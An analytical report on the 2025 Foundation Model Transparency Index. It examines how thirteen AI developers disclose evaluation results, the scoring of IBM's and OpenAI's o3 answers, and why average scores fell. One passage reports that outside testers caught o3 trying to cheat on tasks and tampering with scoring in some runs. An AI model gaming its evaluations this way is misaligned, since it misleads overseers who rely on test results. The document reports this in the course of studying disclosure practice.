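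For the six companies that wrote no answers, the team searched the documents by hand and also ran an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. Within the model domain, which includes the questions about evaluation, the agent found information the team had missed on an average of 3.8 of the 30 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on 2.5. The team checked the agent's finds and did all the scoring itself. But since even experts who knew what to look for had missed relevant material, a few of the zeros for these six companies could be mistakes.

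### Twenty-nine points out of 117

The table shortens the criteria for the nine 2025 indicators on evaluation.

| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: evaluation | Precise results for several capabilities, published by release | 12: all but Midjourney |
| Capabilities: external reproducibility | Open-source code and prompts that reproduce all the reported results | 2: AI21 Labs, IBM |
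| Train-test overlap | The overlap for every reported capability evaluation, and the method | 0 |
| Risks: evaluation | Precise results for most of the risks the company listed, published by release | 4: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Risks: external reproducibility | As for capabilities | 1: IBM |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Names, terms and payments of outside testers, or a statement that there were none | 2: IBM, Writer |
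| External risk evaluation | How many parties the company contracted to evaluate risks, by type, or a statement that there were none | 5: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Mitigations: efficacy | Risk results before and after mitigation, or a statement that the company doesn't mitigate risk in this way | 3: Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Mitigations: external reproducibility | As for capabilities, or a statement that the company doesn't mitigate risk | 0 |

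Wan and colleagues name the companies for every row except pre-deployment risk evaluation, but their percentages show that only IBM and Writer earned that point. IBM scored 100% on Risks, so it met all five indicators. Writer scored 40%, which is two of the five. It got one point for listing its risks, and the other must be for pre-deployment evaluation, because Writer isn't among the companies credited with publishing risk results, making them reproducible or disclosing contracted evaluators. For each of the other eleven companies, the other four indicators account for the whole percentage. Writer may have earned its pre-deployment point by describing an outside test or by stating that there wasn't one.

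The thirteen companies together earned 29 of a possible 117 points, or about 25%. The index does not publish this total, which is the sum of the nine rows. A different choice of indicators would change it.

Developers together earned 19 of 39 possible points on the three indicators for disclosing results (on capabilities, risks and mitigations), but only 3 of 39 on the three for disclosing the means to reproduce those results. The typical developer in 2025 therefore published some test results but gave outsiders little help in checking them.

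Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for disclosing contracted evaluators but missed the one for pre-deployment evaluation. They might have earned both under the old practice, which gave credit for outside tests that a company mentioned. Only two companies met the requirement to disclose terms and payments.

The next table sets the evaluation points beside the overall scores.

| Company | Flagship model | Overall score | Evaluation points (of 9) |
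|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 7 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0 |
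| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 1 |

(Wan and colleagues also give Anthropic's score as 43 in one place and Meta's as 28. Their average of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, only works with 46 and 31.)

IBM ranks first both overall and on evaluation, but below it the two rankings are barely related. Writer came second overall because it disclosed information such as the computing power, energy and money that went into its model. But it earned half as many evaluation points as OpenAI, whose overall score was less than half of Writer's. OpenAI is the only one of the thirteen companies that scored higher on evaluation (44%) than on the whole index (35%). Google came fifth overall but earned only one evaluation point, as did xAI, which tied for last overall.

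A developer's total score is a poor guide to how much it told the public about the dangers of its models. By the index's criteria, only four of the 13 developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and IBM) published risk results at release, and their overall ranks range from first to seventh.

### Do capability results sell while risk results create liability?

Twelve companies report capability results and four report risk results, a gap that Wan and colleagues attribute to incentives. Capability results help a company market its model as better than its competitors'. Reporting risks could increase the company's liability and the chance that customers harmed by those risks will sue. The paper gives this explanation only briefly and doesn't test it against the scores, which support one half of it better than the other.

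More companies published capability results (twelve) than listed the capabilities they had trained for (seven). The pattern was reversed for risks, which nine companies listed but only four published results on.

But some of that gap comes from the criteria themselves. A company could earn the capabilities point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete" evaluation of more than one capability, while the risks point required evaluations covering most of the risks it had listed. A developer that lists ten risks and publishes careful results for four of them therefore gets no point, while one that lists two and publishes results for both gets one. Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Writer listed risks but missed the evaluation point, and some of them may have published results that were too few or too late to count. The team also scored capabilities more leniently than the criterion's wording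 suggested. The evaluations were supposed to relate to the capabilities the company had listed, but at least five companies earned the evaluation point without earning the point for listing capabilities.

Fear of lawsuits also doesn't explain well which companies withheld results. OpenAI and Anthropic both run consumer apps as well as selling access to businesses, so many users might sue them, yet both published risk results and before-and-after results for their mitigations. Amazon and Writer, which the index classes as selling to businesses, published neither. Google and Meta fit the theory better, because both have a lot of money to lose in court and neither got the point. But if companies were mainly worried about lawsuits, it's strange that nine of them published lists of risks. A list proves that the company knew about a danger, which could be more damaging in court than a test result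 showing that the model usually refused to help.

Publishing risk results can also help sales. Wan and colleagues argue that businesses building on a model take on its risks and so want detailed evaluations of them. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* likewise describes transparency as one of the Granite models' selling points "from the beginning". Two of the four developers that sell mainly to businesses published risk results, compared with two of the other nine, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

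The claim about sales holds up better, and its proponents could also use it to explain why so few companies let outsiders check their capability results. A company that has announced a high score on a coding benchmark gains little by releasing the code and prompts, and it may be worse off if outsiders rerun the test and get a lower score. Reporting train-test overlap carries a similar risk, since a large overlap would cast doubt on the score. Companies would not be sued for releasing the prompts for a mathematics test, yet only two of the twelve companies with capability results made them reproducible and none reported the overlap. This is about what one would expect if most of them treated the results as advertising.

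Neither half explains the differences between similar companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the index's authors, attributes companies' current practices mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives. This explanation is close to circular, but it is consistent with the scores on risk evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI published their evaluations, while Google, which has a very similar business, did not receive the point.

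### How IBM scored 95

IBM scored 95, ten points above the index's previous record. The company earned all 34 upstream points, 28 of 30 in the model domain and 33 of 36 downstream. The two points it missed in the model domain were both about evaluation. One was for train-test overlap, which IBM hadn't measured for its Granite 3 models but promised to report for Granite 4, and the other was for reproducible evaluations of mitigations.

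For the first time, the team had given companies an example of a good answer to each question. Wan and colleagues observe that almost every IBM answer follows the format of the example. The example and IBM's answer on risks also open with the same words, "We consider the following risks when developing and evaluating the model", followed by a numbered list.

Copying the format seems harmless, and even helpful, because it makes answers easy to compare. The content of the lists is IBM's own. It includes unflattering capability results, such as 8.12 on AIME 2024, a set of hard problems from a mathematics competition, alongside 89.73 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. A company that only wanted to look good would have left out the AIME score. The copying does show that IBM worked through the form carefully.

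The answers on evaluation are weaker than the score of seven out of nine suggests. Stanford CRFM published the answers alongside the criteria.

IBM wrote that all its capability benchmarks were open source and that outsiders could recreate its results with common tools such as lm-eval, a public program for running benchmarks. It linked to the program but gave none of its own settings. The scorers accepted this because the program includes code and prompts. Their reading is defensible, since the rule doesn't require the company's internal code, but it brings back much of the 2023 presumption that standard benchmarks are reproducible, which the new rule was meant to replace. Other developers that publish results on standard benchmarks could have made a similar statement. Six of the thirteen companies didn't write their own answers, and one of them could plausibly have lost the point only because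 no such statement was made.

The seven risk results come from AttaQ, a test set that IBM's researchers published, and range from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. Elsewhere in the report, IBM says it holds back any model that averages below 0.8. The results average about 0.85, so readers can see that the model passed narrowly. This is more informative than most of what the index collects. But the results are for Granite 3.0, while IBM's flagship was Granite 3.3. In its answer on capabilities, IBM also gives an unexplained AttaQ score of 8.15, presumably a slip or a different scale. IBM lost no points for either problem.

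IBM's list of risks covers explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. It doesn't name cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are both in the index team's example. IBM may have had good reason to leave them out, since its model is small. The version whose costs it disclosed has 8 billion parameters and cost about $10 million to build. Still, the point IBM scored counts as much as one scored by a developer that tested a far more capable model for help with weapons.

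IBM's answer about outside testers shows why it was worth asking for the terms of testing as well as the testers' names. IBM named two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, and disclosed that it pays them to attack selected Granite models before release. Both firms send their results directly to IBM. IBM also gave early access to two organisations that run public leaderboards, and wrote that it can choose not to have the results published after seeing them. If only names had been required, readers would have learned that four outside organisations had tested Granite models. Knowing the terms, readers can also infer that good leaderboard results are more likely to reach them than bad ones.

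IBM's point for the efficacy of mitigations is the hardest to defend. IBM said it doesn't measure risk before mitigation because the model can't yet follow instructions at that stage and the usual tests don't suit it. That reasonably explains the lack of results, but the criteria make an exception only for a company that "does not mitigate risk in this way", and two questions earlier IBM had said that it does mitigate risk, through supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers). The scorers gave it the point anyway. IBM repeated its answer word for word for the next indicator, on reproducing such evaluations, and the scorers gave it zero, noting that the exception there was narrower.

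Only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore disclose evaluations of how well their mitigations work, not the three that Wan and colleagues report. Without its point for this, IBM would have six evaluation points, still the most of any company, and the total would be 28 of 117.

### Ties between the index and the companies it scores

The institutes that house the index, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its parent, Stanford HAI, have relationships with many of the companies in the 2025 edition, including partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this in their conflict-of-interest statement and write that the relationships did not affect the method, the scoring or the results. They don't say how much money is involved or what each partner gets, so their disclosure would probably not have earned the point under the index's own rule for outside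 testers.

Several of the authors have had personal ties as well. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, joined Google in October 2025. According to the statement, the team had already finished all the scores, Klyman did no further work on the project, and Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Percy Liang worked at Google as a postdoctoral researcher until 2012, consulted for Microsoft until 2023 and co-founded Together AI, another AI company. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024. The other four authors report no affiliation with any company in the index.

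The statement is unusually full for a paper of this kind, but it could have gone further. Yoav Shoham, one of AI21 Labs' contacts for the transparency index, co-wrote Stanford's 2025 AI Index report with Nestor Maslej, who worked on the transparency index. Readers might want to know about this connection given that AI21 Labs came third, even though co-writing a report isn't an affiliation with a company.

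There is little sign that any of this changed the ranking. Google is a partner, used to employ two of the authors and now employs a third, but it got only one of the nine evaluation points. IBM got a generous reading on mitigations, but one point out of 95 makes little difference, and the team may have been just as generous to others. Readers can check the scoring themselves, since the team published IBM's answers, the criteria and its reasons for each score.

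## Why the average fell between 2024 and 2025

Stanford University (2025) announced in releasing the third edition that "transparency has declined since 2024". The average score had fallen from 57.93 to 40.69, about four points above the 37 of 2023. But more changed between the two editions than what companies chose to disclose. The 2025 edition covered a different set of companies, the index team wrote six of the reports itself, every returning company had a new flagship model, and 91 of the 100 questions were new or reworked. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that all of these changes may have contributed to the fall. They adjust for the different set of companies by looking separately at those in both editions, which removes most of the fall.

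### Different companies

Nine companies have scores for both years, and six of them have scores for all three editions.

| Company | Flagship in 2024 | Flagship in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite | Granite 3.3 | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | Palmyra X5 | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express | Nova Premier | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
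| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Jamba 1.6 | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 4 | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Mistral Medium 3 | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine | | | | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The nine companies had 498 points between them in 2024 and 443 in 2025, so their average fell by about 6 points, not 17. (With the lower scores that the paper prints in one passage, 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, the 2025 average would be 48.6.)

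Returning companies account for 6.1 points of the drop, and the other 11 come from companies leaving and joining. Adept, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Stability AI dropped out after 2024. They had averaged 62.6, and Hugging Face had been the top scorer with 85. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Removing the five companies that left lowers the 2024 average by 2.6 points, and adding the four newcomers lowers the 2025 average by 8.5.

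The index had never scored the newcomers before, so their low scores don't show that they had become less transparent. In 2024, a company had to submit a report to get a score. The index team contacted xAI that year, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, but xAI didn't submit one. The 2024 average therefore covered only companies that were willing to report. In 2025 the team scored six companies that weren't willing to, so the 2025 average is probably the better guide to the industry, and some of the apparent decline corrects the 2024 figure.

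The 6-point fall in the returning companies' average depends heavily on a few companies. Meta and Mistral together lost 66 points, more than the net loss of all nine, and the average of the other seven rose by 1.6 points. IBM and Writer kept the average from falling further. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than before, and the median score fell from 55 to 41. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 34 points in 2024 to 77 in 2025.

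The six companies scored in all three years averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. The 2025 average is higher than the 2023 average only because AI21 Labs and Amazon rose from very low scores. The average for the other four, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rose from 44.5 to 51.8 and then fell to 38.3.

### Different authors

Every company scored in 2024 wrote its own report. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The seven reports that companies wrote in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six that the index team wrote averaged 25.

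Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for this gap. The main one is that a company writing its own report can reveal facts that outsiders could not have found. This fits the 2024 results, in which new information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44. The explanation also fits the pattern across topics. For 59% of the 2025 questions on data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored. The figure was 17% for questions about the model itself, which include those on evaluation, and 22% for questions about its distribution and use.

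The second explanation is that companies that decline to write a report are more secretive anyway. To test this, the team picked six indicators that a company can only meet by publishing something anyone can find, such as the model's weights. Companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of the six on average and the others met 3.5, a much smaller gap than in the total scores. But all thirteen companies met two of the six, the change log and the terms of use. On the other four, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, so the companies without their own reports scored 58% as much as the others, compared with 46% on the whole index. Secrecy therefore probably explains more of the gap than the team's comparison suggests, although four indicators are weak evidence.

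The evaluation scores give some support to both explanations. Three of the nine evaluation indicators cover test results. Companies that wrote their own reports met 57% of these, and the rest met 39%. The other six mostly require things that a company could easily supply in the report itself, such as a link to code or the terms on which outsiders had tested the model. Companies that wrote reports met 21% of these, and the rest met 3%, which is a single point that Anthropic got for disclosing its contracted evaluators. Some companies may have lost points on reproducibility and outside testing because they didn't write a report, but that matters less for results, which had to be public by the model's release.

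A change in who wrote the reports may explain much of the 6-point fall in the returning companies' average. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and they account for 42 of the net 55 points that the nine returning companies lost. The average for the seven that wrote their own reports in both years fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1.

Authorship does not account for all 42 points, though. Anthropic lost only five of them, and it responded at length to the team's draft. For 27 of the 100 indicators, it gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage. Anthropic would presumably have said the same in a report of its own. Amazon and Google, which wrote their own reports, acknowledged not disclosing the information for 33 and 30 indicators respectively.

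The 11 points from the change of companies are also harder to interpret because the team wrote the reports for all four newcomers. Some of these companies might have scored higher if they had cooperated.

### Different models

None of the nine companies entered the same model in both years. Each change in the table therefore reflects a comparison between the documentation of two products, so a falling score is hard to interpret. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of Jurassic-2's training data but declined to give the equivalent figure for Jamba 1.6. Someone deciding whether to use Jamba therefore knows less than a Jurassic-2 customer did, even though the company has not retracted the earlier figure.

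Mistral is the extreme case, with a fall of 37 points. In 2024 it chose to enter Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 the index team chose Mistral Medium 3, which is closed. Mistral lost all 15 of its points on the inputs to the model and 22 points on everything else. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* had warned that companies might pick their most transparent model to raise their scores. There is no evidence that Mistral did so on purpose, but its choice of model may well have raised its 2024 score, and part of the fall may just be the loss of that advantage.

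IBM's score rose. Its 2024 flagship was available only through IBM's service, while its 2025 flagship had open weights. AI21 Labs also switched from a closed flagship to an open one, but its score fell by nine points.

A change of model is a weaker excuse for a lower score than a change of companies or authors. The index is meant to measure what companies disclose about the models that matter now, so a company that documents its new flagship less thoroughly than its old one has become less transparent in the sense most readers care about.

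### Different questions

The best comparison would score the same companies on only the nine questions that stayed the same. Wan and colleagues describe this comparison as the most controlled one possible, but they use it to discuss how the companies' answers changed and don't report a score for it. Even if they did, nine questions would be a small sample of a 100-question index.

The new questions may have lowered the average or raised it. The team set out to make the standard higher, and some questions clearly did lower scores. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI described its processing of training data as "rigorous filtering" and got no point, because the question asked for all of the methods. But other changes made points easier to get. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and a company that can't estimate its energy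 use because a supplier holds the figures can score by explaining what it lacks and why. The sample answers the team provided evidently helped IBM, too.

Comparing scores from 2024 and 2025 can be misleading because the questions changed. The average Capabilities score fell from 89% to 40%, even though twelve of the thirteen companies published capability results in 2025. The 2025 score is low because of the other three questions, two of which are stricter than before and one of which is new. The average Model Mitigations score rose from 31% to 37% because that subdomain now includes a question about protecting the model's weights from theft, which eight companies passed. Without that question, the 2025 average is 31%.

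### The evaluation questions compared

The next table matches each of the nine 2025 evaluation indicators with the closest earlier indicator. It uses pass rates from 2023, when the questions were the same as in 2024.

| 2025 indicator | Nearest earlier indicator | Passed in 2023 (of 10) | Passed in 2025 (of 13) | Can the rates be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: evaluation | The same | 6 | 12 | Yes, roughly |
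| Capabilities: external reproducibility | The same, but a description was enough | 5 | 2 | No, code and prompts now required |
| Train-test overlap | None | – | 0 | No |
| Risks: evaluation | Evaluation of unintentional harm; of intentional harm | 2; 0 | 4 | Partly, since results must now cover most of the listed risks |
| Risks: external reproducibility | Reproducibility for unintentional harm; for intentional harm | 2; 1 | 1 | No, code and prompts now required |
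| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Third-party evaluation of risks | 4 | 2 | No, asks for terms and payments instead of findings |
| External risk evaluation | Third-party evaluation of risks | 4 | 5 | No, asks how many evaluators the company hired |
| Mitigations: efficacy | Evaluation of mitigations | 4 | 3 | No, needs results from before and after mitigation |
| Mitigations: external reproducibility | The same, but a description was enough | 0 (at least one company passed in 2024) | 0 | No, code and prompts now required |

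The clearest change is that the share of companies publishing capability results rose from 60% to 92%. Both versions of the question require measurements of more than one capability by the time of release. The rise isn't only due to a change in which companies were scored, because AI21 Labs and Amazon both failed to earn the point in 2023 and earned it in 2025.

The apparent fall in reproducible capability evaluations, however, is almost no evidence of a change in company behaviour. In 2024, the fourteen companies averaged 89% on the five Capabilities questions, missing only 8 of 70 points. Even if all 8 were lost on reproducibility, at least six companies passed that question, compared with two in 2025. Between the two years, the team stopped presuming that results on standard benchmarks were reproducible, so a company that published the same information in both years could have passed in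 2024 and failed in 2025.

In the 2024 edition, five of the fourteen companies published evaluations of unintentional harm, up from two of ten in 2023, and four published evaluations of intentional harm, up from none. This looks like real progress because the questions were identical, although the companies were not all the same. Risks had the third-largest improvement of any topic in 2024, after computing power and data labour. Still, many more companies described their models' risks than measured them, with twelve providing descriptions that year.

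Four of thirteen companies (31%) passed the 2025 question, compared with 36% and 29% for the two 2024 questions. The new question is harder in one respect, since a company that lists many risks has to publish results for most of them. These pass rates therefore give no reason to think that companies published fewer risk results in 2025, even though the average score fell, and companies might even have disclosed slightly more.

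The companies earning points for evaluating risks and mitigations changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, Google and Meta were the only two with a point for evaluating unintentional harm, and both also had the point for evaluating mitigations. In 2025, neither had a point for evaluating risks or mitigations, while Anthropic and OpenAI had both. Google and Meta each went from six of the fourteen evaluation points in 2023 (43%) to one of nine in 2025 (11%).

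Stricter wording could explain some of that, but Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same wording and passed.

### What companies stopped disclosing

Wan and colleagues give examples of companies that disclosed something in 2024 and no longer did in 2025. There are thirteen, if one counts each indicator separately:

- AI21 Labs: the size of the training data, and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of training
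- Amazon: how it manages and announces new versions of its models
- Meta: the number of chips used in training, the instructions for creating data, the stages of training, the objectives of training, and the behaviours it permits or restricts in the model
- Mistral: the weights
- OpenAI: the company that supplied its computing power, and how it enforces its usage policies

One fair test of whether a developer withdrew information or the question changed is whether the old answer would still earn the point. AI21 Labs' answer on data size, "1.2 trillion tokens", would, because that question has hardly changed. OpenAI's 2024 answer on its computing supplier, "Microsoft Azure", would too, since the index team's model answer for 2025 is a single sentence naming a cloud provider. In Stanford CRFM's 2025 report, OpenAI's entry for that question is "Not disclosed".

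Meta's chip disclosures are a less convincing example. For Llama 2, Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it reported 7.38 million hours of use on a newer chip, the H100, but not the number of chips. The rule requires that number, so Meta lost the point. But the hours are more useful for estimating how much computing power went into the model, since a chip count is of little use without knowing how long the chips ran.

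If each of the thirteen withdrawals lowered a company's score by one point, together they would account for 1.4 points of the 6.1-point fall in the returning companies' average. These are only examples, so withdrawals could account for more. Wan and colleagues link them to AI's transition from a research field to a commercial market. Consistent with that explanation, Google said that publishing the computing power behind its models could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help bad actors with reverse engineering.

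The thirteen are about data, computing power, release and policies, and none concerns an evaluation. Most are facts that companies had been persuaded to reveal through the 2024 questionnaire or had published when their models were less valuable.

Meta came closest to withdrawing evaluations. It published a technical report, the usual place for test results, for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Meta lost 13 of its 29 points in the model domain, which contains the evaluation questions, and in 2025 it got no points for mitigations, even for listing them. It still published capability results for Llama 4 in time for the release.

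## OpenAI's o3, scored indicator by indicator

On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a smaller model, o4-mini. The same day, it published a 33-page report on both models, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025). Most of what OpenAI later reported to the index about o3's evaluations came from that card, and the company earned four of the nine evaluation points.

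The table uses the index's numbering. For each indicator, Stanford CRFM publishes OpenAI's answer, the passages that support it, the score and the reason for it, and the criteria.

| Indicator | What the criteria require | What OpenAI answered | Score and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44. Capabilities: evaluation | Precise results for "multiple capabilities", published by release | The system card's results on coding, languages and hacking | 1: several capabilities covered, though OpenAI gave no precise list of them |
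| 45. Capabilities: external reproducibility | Open-source code and prompts that reproduce "all capability evaluations" | Two open-source repositories | 0: they don't cover every reported test |
| 46. Train-test overlap | The overlap for "every capability evaluation", and the method | "Not disclosed" | 0 |
| 48. Risks: evaluation | Precise results for "the majority" of the listed risks, published by release | Results on disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucination, bias and other risks | 1: results for each listed risk |
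| 49. Risks: external reproducibility | As for 45, for "all risk evaluations" | The same two repositories | 0: they don't seem to cover some tests |
| 50. Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Outside testers' names, terms and payments, or a statement that there were none | A passage on outside testers | 0: no terms or payments |
| 51. External risk evaluation | Statistics on "all contracted parties" that evaluate risks, or a statement that there are none | The same passage | 1: two contracted parties disclosed |
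| 54. Mitigations: efficacy | Risk results before and after mitigation, or a statement that the developer doesn't mitigate risk in this way | Results with and without refusal training | 1: shows the combined effect of the safeguards |
| 55. Mitigations: external reproducibility | As for 45, for "all mitigations evaluations", or a statement that the developer doesn't mitigate risk | "Not disclosed" | 0 |

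### The points for publishing results

OpenAI's answer on capabilities gave three headline figures, and only one of them measures the o3 that customers got. The first is 71% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model fixes real software bugs. According to OpenAI's card, that score belongs to a "helpful-only" version, which the company trained for internal testing to answer every request, including unsafe ones. The second, 98.7%, isn't a score for o3 at all. It is the share of unsafe conversations about biological threats that a separate monitoring system caught, 305 out of 309. The third, 0.888 on a translated test of general knowledge, does belong to o3, apparently at its high reasoning setting. (OpenAI calls it an average across 13 languages, but the card's table lists 14.)

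The scorers were right to give the point anyway. The criteria require clear numbers on more than one capability, and the card has plenty for the version OpenAI launched, such as 44% on a test of reproducing code changes by the company's own engineers. But someone who read only OpenAI's answer would attribute the 71% to the public model, though the supporting quotation below it names the right version.

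OpenAI also clearly earned the point for risk results. The card has results on all three risks OpenAI had listed under the previous indicator: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. In its answer, though, OpenAI mostly cited other results, on matters such as harassment, bias and made-up facts. Some of these are unflattering. For example, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time on a set of questions about people, about twice the rate of its predecessor o1.

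Some tests helped to earn both points. SWE-bench Verified and the hacking exercises count as risk results because they are in the card's chapter on dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI also cited them as capability results. That's reasonable, since skill at hacking is both a capability and a risk, but it means two points don't always represent two separate sets of tests.

### Why open repositories earned nothing

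OpenAI had released two collections of testing code and prompts under an open-source licence. It told the index's researchers anyone could use them to reproduce "the public benchmark results" for o3. The criteria require code for all the results, but the card reports several tests that outsiders can't run. One uses 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from OpenAI's bank of job interview questions. Another uses the company's private code, and OpenAI ran it without web access to prevent leaks.

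Even the public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is hard to repeat exactly, because OpenAI used 477 tasks that it had checked on its own systems and gave the model internal tools for editing and debugging files.

The zero follows from the rule, but the rule means that a developer can lose the point by adding a private test to a set of public ones. IBM passed by reporting only public benchmarks and linking to a public program for running them. Private tests are often better evidence, because a model is less likely to have seen the answers. The index could avoid penalising private tests by requiring code for most of the reported evaluations, much as it requires results for most of the listed risks.

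The scorers rejected the same repositories for risk evaluations and gave Cyber Range as an example of a test the repositories didn't seem to cover. In this test, the model must break into a simulated company network and steal data. OpenAI may have good reason not to publish it, since future models could learn the solution from the code. The criteria for reproducible risk evaluations no longer make allowance for this risk.

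### Three scores for one passage

OpenAI answered three questions with the same passage from its card. The passage describes how the company let outsiders test early and near-final versions of o3, and it names two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. The supporting notes add METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Pattern Labs (a security firm). The passage earned the point for contracted evaluators but not the points for pre-deployment evaluation or specialised access, a tenth indicator that covers who gets early or deeper access to the model.

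The card includes many of the testers' findings, so the zero for pre-deployment evaluation may seem harsh. METR spent 15 days testing o3 and caught it trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, which was to make code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Pattern Labs reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

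The card gives no findings from either government institute. Because it also omits the terms of the testing, readers can't tell whether the institutes found nothing notable, agreed to keep quiet or weren't asked for a summary. They also can't tell whether OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing its full report, which the card links to. A sentence or two on who controlled publication and who paid whom would have resolved these questions and probably earned the point.

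But the indicator gives no credit for anything short of that. For Grok 3, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes only a promise to use "qualified external red teams", meaning outsiders who attack a model to find its weaknesses. xAI named no testers and published no findings, and it got the same zero as OpenAI. A developer that said nobody outside had tested its model would have scored higher than either company.

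The other two scores are harder to reconcile. The scorers withheld the point for specialised access because OpenAI had named two organisations without making clear whether these were all of them, and the point required statistics about all. They gave the point for contracted evaluators, writing that OpenAI "discloses two contracted parties who evaluated risks". But the criteria for that point also require statistics on all the parties, broken down by type, and OpenAI gave no such breakdown in either answer.

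One could defend the difference by arguing that a chapter on outside testing is where a developer would list all its risk evaluators, whereas early access may also go to customers and academics whom such a chapter wouldn't mention. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* has a case of this. Anthropic wrote that the US and UK institutes were the only government partners with early access to Claude 4, but that some customers had it too and it couldn't say how many. The scorers gave it zero. (Anthropic objected that the number of early customers says little about how responsible a company is, which seems fair.)

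This defence doesn't justify giving OpenAI the point, because the passage doesn't list all the risk evaluators either. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes external red-teamers who looked for unsafe answers to images. The scorers counted two parties, although the notes in front of them named five. The two in the quotation they relied on are the government institutes. OpenAI says it consulted them, but doesn't say in the passage that it had contracted them.

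The criteria therefore don't justify the different scores. Wan and colleagues seem to usually apply the strict reading to specialised access, since they gave that point only to Amazon and IBM, so the lenient score for contracted evaluators is probably the mistake. Removing it would make little difference to OpenAI's total, which would fall from 35 to 34, but would cut its evaluation score by a quarter, from four points to three.

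### With and without refusals

OpenAI earned the efficacy point by comparing the helpful-only version of o3 with the launched version. In one biology test, the helpful-only version could answer questions about every stage of making a weapon, while the launched version consistently refused those about operational planning.

Readers can learn much less from the cybersecurity comparison that OpenAI also cited, because neither version could complete either Cyber Range scenario unaided or with hints, and a safeguard can't lower a success rate of zero. Both o3 and o4-mini succeeded only when OpenAI gave them part of the solution code.

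The scorers noticed another gap. OpenAI had listed three mitigations for o3: training it to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, to refuse to identify people in photos, and to refuse dangerous biology requests. The scorers wrote that the comparison didn't show how well the first worked, or refusal training on its own, but they gave the point because it did show the combined effect of refusals and monitoring. This is generous but defensible, because the criteria require results from before and after mitigation, but not separate results for each measure. OpenAI's case is certainly stronger than that of IBM, which earned the same point with no results from before mitigation.

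### What the indicators never ask

None of the nine indicators asks how a developer ran its tests. OpenAI's card answers many of the questions a careful reader would have, and the company got no credit for it:

- **Number of runs.** OpenAI ran each hacking exercise 16 times, and averaged four attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified.
- **Uncertainty.** It calculated 95% confidence intervals for its single-attempt success rates and explained why they may be too narrow.
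- **Sampling settings.** For a few tests, it said that the model used high reasoning effort.
- **Tools.** For the hacking tests, o3 had a Linux system with common attack software. OpenAI also said which results came from models without web access.
- **Elicitation effort.** It tried special training, different prompts and extra tools "where relevant", and warned that the results were a lower bound on what the models could do.

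These details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking exercises, counting an exercise as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 12 is

pass@12 = 1 − (1 − p)^12

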